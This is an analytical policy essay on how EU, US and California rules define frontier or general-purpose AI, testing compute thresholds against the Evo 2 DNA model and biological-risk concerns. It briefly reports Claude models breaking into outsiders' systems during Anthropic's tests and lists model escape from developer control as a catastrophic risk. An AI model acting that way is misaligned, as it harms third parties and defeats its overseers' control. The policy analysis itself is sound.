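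Neither set of rules covers specialised biological models, because they don't write prose and designing proteins is not one of the high-risk fields. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research, as many of these are. Its military exemption excludes other dangerous narrow systems, including software for choosing targets.

### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 treated biology differently. It required companies to report to the government on what it called dual-use foundation models. The Federal Register (2023) prints the definition, which describes a model that

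- is trained on broad data
- has at least tens of billions of parameters
- works in a wide range of contexts
- performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or could easily be modified to do so.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

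The order's definition and its lower threshold don't fit together well. A DNA model with seven billion parameters meets little of the definition, but the lower threshold could have covered it. The drafters seem to have decided that for biology, the type of data mattered more than breadth. Companies would have had to report their training plans, their security measures and the results of any tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

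California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has no separate threshold for biology (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model counts as a "frontier model" if its training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each new one, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

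The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident has to involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision
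- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user

A narrow system could in principle contribute to an incident of the first or second kind, but the law would not apply to it. The legislature acknowledged that foundation models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further laws, but that statement does not cover narrow systems.

SB 53 covers some risks of losing control that the EU definition may leave out. Large developers must assess the danger from models they use only internally and send summaries to a state agency every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems all happened during Anthropic's own tests, so it makes sense to cover internal use.

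### The Bletchley Declaration and the reports that followed

Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at Bletchley Park in England that November. The British government had defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models, according to Out-Law News. The declaration also covered "relevant specific narrow AI" whose harmful capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It named biotechnology as a field of special concern.

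This is the only one of these texts that puts narrow and general systems side by side, but it is not a law. It also doesn't explain how to tell which narrow systems are relevant, so no one can check its accuracy against real systems.

The summit also led to a series of scientific reports, which have mostly returned to general systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* runs to more than 200 pages on general-purpose AI and has contributions from 100 experts, according to *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia. Limiting the scope keeps a large subject manageable, but governments can't use the report to find out whether general systems are more dangerous than narrow ones.

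### Running Evo 2 through the rules

Evo 2, the DNA model, is a good test of the thresholds because it is large, specialised and well documented. A standard estimate of the computing power used in training is

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. The formula matches an example in the Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes, where training a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

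*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes two versions of the model. The larger one has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each one letter of DNA. Training it took an estimated 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24, operations. The smaller one has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 1.0 × 10^23.

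This comparison uses two invented models, a small protein model with 100 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens and a leading language model with a trillion parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens. Both are plausible, since Epoch AI reports that biological models have taken between 10^17 and 10^24 operations to train and that leading AI companies use about 100 times as many as the largest biological models.

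| Model | Operations | EU: general-purpose | EU: presumed systemic risk | 2023 US order | California: frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small protein model (invented) | 6 × 10^19 | No | No | No | No |
| Small language model from the EU guidelines | 7.5 × 10^22 | Not by the rule of thumb | No | No | No |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 1.0 × 10^23 | Probably not | No | Borderline | No |
| Evo 2, larger version | 2.2 × 10^24 | Probably not | No | Yes | No |
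| Leading language model (invented) | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the revoked order would clearly have covered the larger version of Evo 2. The smaller version is so close to the order's biological threshold that rounding decides the result. With 6.9 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the estimate would fall just below 10^23. (The formula also leaves out some of the work a model does on long sequences, which might push the total back above it.)

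The EU answer is only "probably not" because the rule of thumb wasn't written with DNA in mind. People can't converse in DNA, and the Commission's reasons for singling out language don't apply to Evo 2, although Brixi and colleagues call it a language model and emphasise its "generalist capabilities". A lawyer could still argue that Evo 2 does enough different biological tasks to qualify as an exception.

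Classifying Evo 2 as a general-purpose model under the EU AI Act would change very little. Its training used well below 10^25 operations, so it would not be presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developers would have no duty to test it for dangerous abilities. They released it openly, which would also exempt them from most of the documentation requirements. They would mainly have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and they have already published the data itself.

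Ignoring Evo 2 may not be a mistake, because the model as released is bad at predicting how human viruses mutate and is probably not very dangerous. The order's biological threshold would have caught it, but would have missed a much smaller model trained on exactly the viruses that Evo 2's developers removed from its training data.

Of the 1,009 models whose training data Epoch AI could identify, 38 used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Models trained on GISAID are mostly about pathogens. Most biological models have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, so very few of these 38 probably took as many as 10^23 operations to train. The same is probably true of the 13 unnamed tools rated Red in the Global Risk Index.

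A compute threshold also can't distinguish Evo 2 from a retrained copy, because retraining on the scale of Kamile Lukosiute's $760 weekend project barely increases the total number of operations.

### The case for a general-purpose category

The best argument for separate rules on general models is that nobody can list all their uses in advance. A company that sells software for sorting job applications knows its product affects employment, so a rule about employment can cover it. The developer of a language model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to sort job applications, teach chemistry or look for flaws in a bank's software. The European Commission also says that companies building products on a general model depend on its developer for information about what it can do. Having the developer test the model once is also cheaper than asking thousands of customers to test it separately.

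Rules that depended on the developer's intentions would have missed two dangerous capabilities. Language models learnt hazardous biology along with ordinary biology, and Opus 5 learnt to write exploits even though Anthropic had kept cyber tasks out of its training.

Critics object that the category is too vague and excludes dangerous narrow models. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance expert quoted by PPC Land, pointed to the passages that exempt models trained for one narrow task even when they exceed the threshold.

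Some specialised models, like general ones, have many uses that their developers can't foresee. Of the 1,196 biological models in Epoch AI's database, 253 (21%) are fine-tuned versions of earlier models, and 58 of those build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. Much as with a language model, other people decide how ESM-2 is used. If unforeseeable use is the reason for regulating general models, it is also a reason to regulate the most widely reused biological ones.

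### The case for compute thresholds

Computing power is attractive to lawmakers because it is easy to count. It combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in a single number, which a developer can estimate before training begins. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether developers can tell early and easily if the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute makes it easy for developers to tell early, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because companies often keep the figures secret.

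Compute is also a reasonable predictor of hazardous knowledge among general models, as the *Safetywashing* results showed.

The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". One reason is that developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halved every year. A little over three years later, matching a model that took 10^26 operations would take only 10^25, and California's law would not cover the new model. Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but the law would then also cover more models that use large amounts of compute inefficiently.

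A compute threshold that suits one field may also be wrong for another. A single threshold for language models makes some sense, because chemistry, hacking and persuasion all draw on text. In biology, progress depends more on data than on compute, and Epoch AI thinks this may be even more true of misuse. If so, no compute threshold would work very well for biology, including the lower one in the American order.

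A threshold also can't pick out the most dangerous of the leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview are both almost certainly above 10^25 operations, but only one of them was good at writing exploits. Supporters can reply that the threshold is only needed to select models for testing, and that the tests can then tell them apart. This is a good reply as long as the tests happen. It also implies that the threshold should be fairly low, because an unnecessary test does much less harm than a missed catastrophe.

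### What could replace generality?

**Type of data.** A developer knows what data it will use before training starts, so a rule about data can apply early. But a rule covering every model trained on biological data would flag more than a thousand models, of which perhaps 1% would deserve immediate attention, judging by the Global Risk Index. A rule covering only models trained on data from viruses that infect people would be much more precise. It would not cover Evo 2 as released, but it would cover a copy that someone had retrained on those viruses. It would also burden vaccine researchers, who need the same data, and an anonymous person who retrains a downloaded model is unlikely to comply.

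The AI Act already allows the use of benchmarks to identify models with systemic risk, and the Commission has said it might one day use them to judge generality as well. A capability index based on benchmarks would be better than compute at identifying small but capable language models. It wouldn't help with Evo 2, because the benchmarks can't be run on it. Models can also be scored only after training, when a developer has already spent the money and may be reluctant to hold the model back.

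Autonomy predicts whether a system will do something unauthorised better than breadth does. Both the EU and California mention autonomy in their definitions of AI, but neither sets a threshold. A threshold would be hard to apply to developers, because the customer decides how long the system runs and what it can access. A rule about autonomy would therefore have to apply to whoever operates the system. It would not cover an expert who misuses a biological model, because the model only has to answer the expert's requests.

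**Direct tests.** Testing for a dangerous ability avoids the need for a proxy, but Ho and Berg found that biological benchmarks soon become too easy. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that dangerous biological ability is unlikely to appear at one clear threshold, because a user also needs materials, equipment and a workable procedure. A law that depended on tests would still have to define how much ability counts as dangerous.

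Testing can be quick when a developer cooperates. In April 2026, SecureBio had about a week to examine two unreleased versions of GPT-5.5 with the filter on biological content switched off. Tests for specialised models also exist. According to Princeton CITP, the researchers who measured how well Evo 2 handles human viruses released their method as a framework called BioRiskEval.

However, few developers run such tests on biological models before release. In Epoch AI's survey, about 30 models (2.5%) had a documented risk assessment, and 60% of those were leading language models. The other 12 or so were biological models, roughly 1% of all models surveyed. By the same calculation, about nine biological models were tested for dangerous abilities.

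Those numbers are approximate because Epoch AI relied on published papers and had a language model extract most of the information. Some laboratories may have tested their models without writing about it. Evo 2 is one of the few biological models with a documented assessment, although no American rule required one when it came out in February 2025.

A workable law would probably combine these measures, using a simple rule to decide which models need testing and a direct test to decide how to regulate them. The rule could be based on compute for language models and on training with the sequences of dangerous viruses for biological models. The 38 models that Epoch AI identified as trained on GISAID data are few enough for specialists to examine one by one, but universities build most biological models, so someone else would probably have to pay for the tests.
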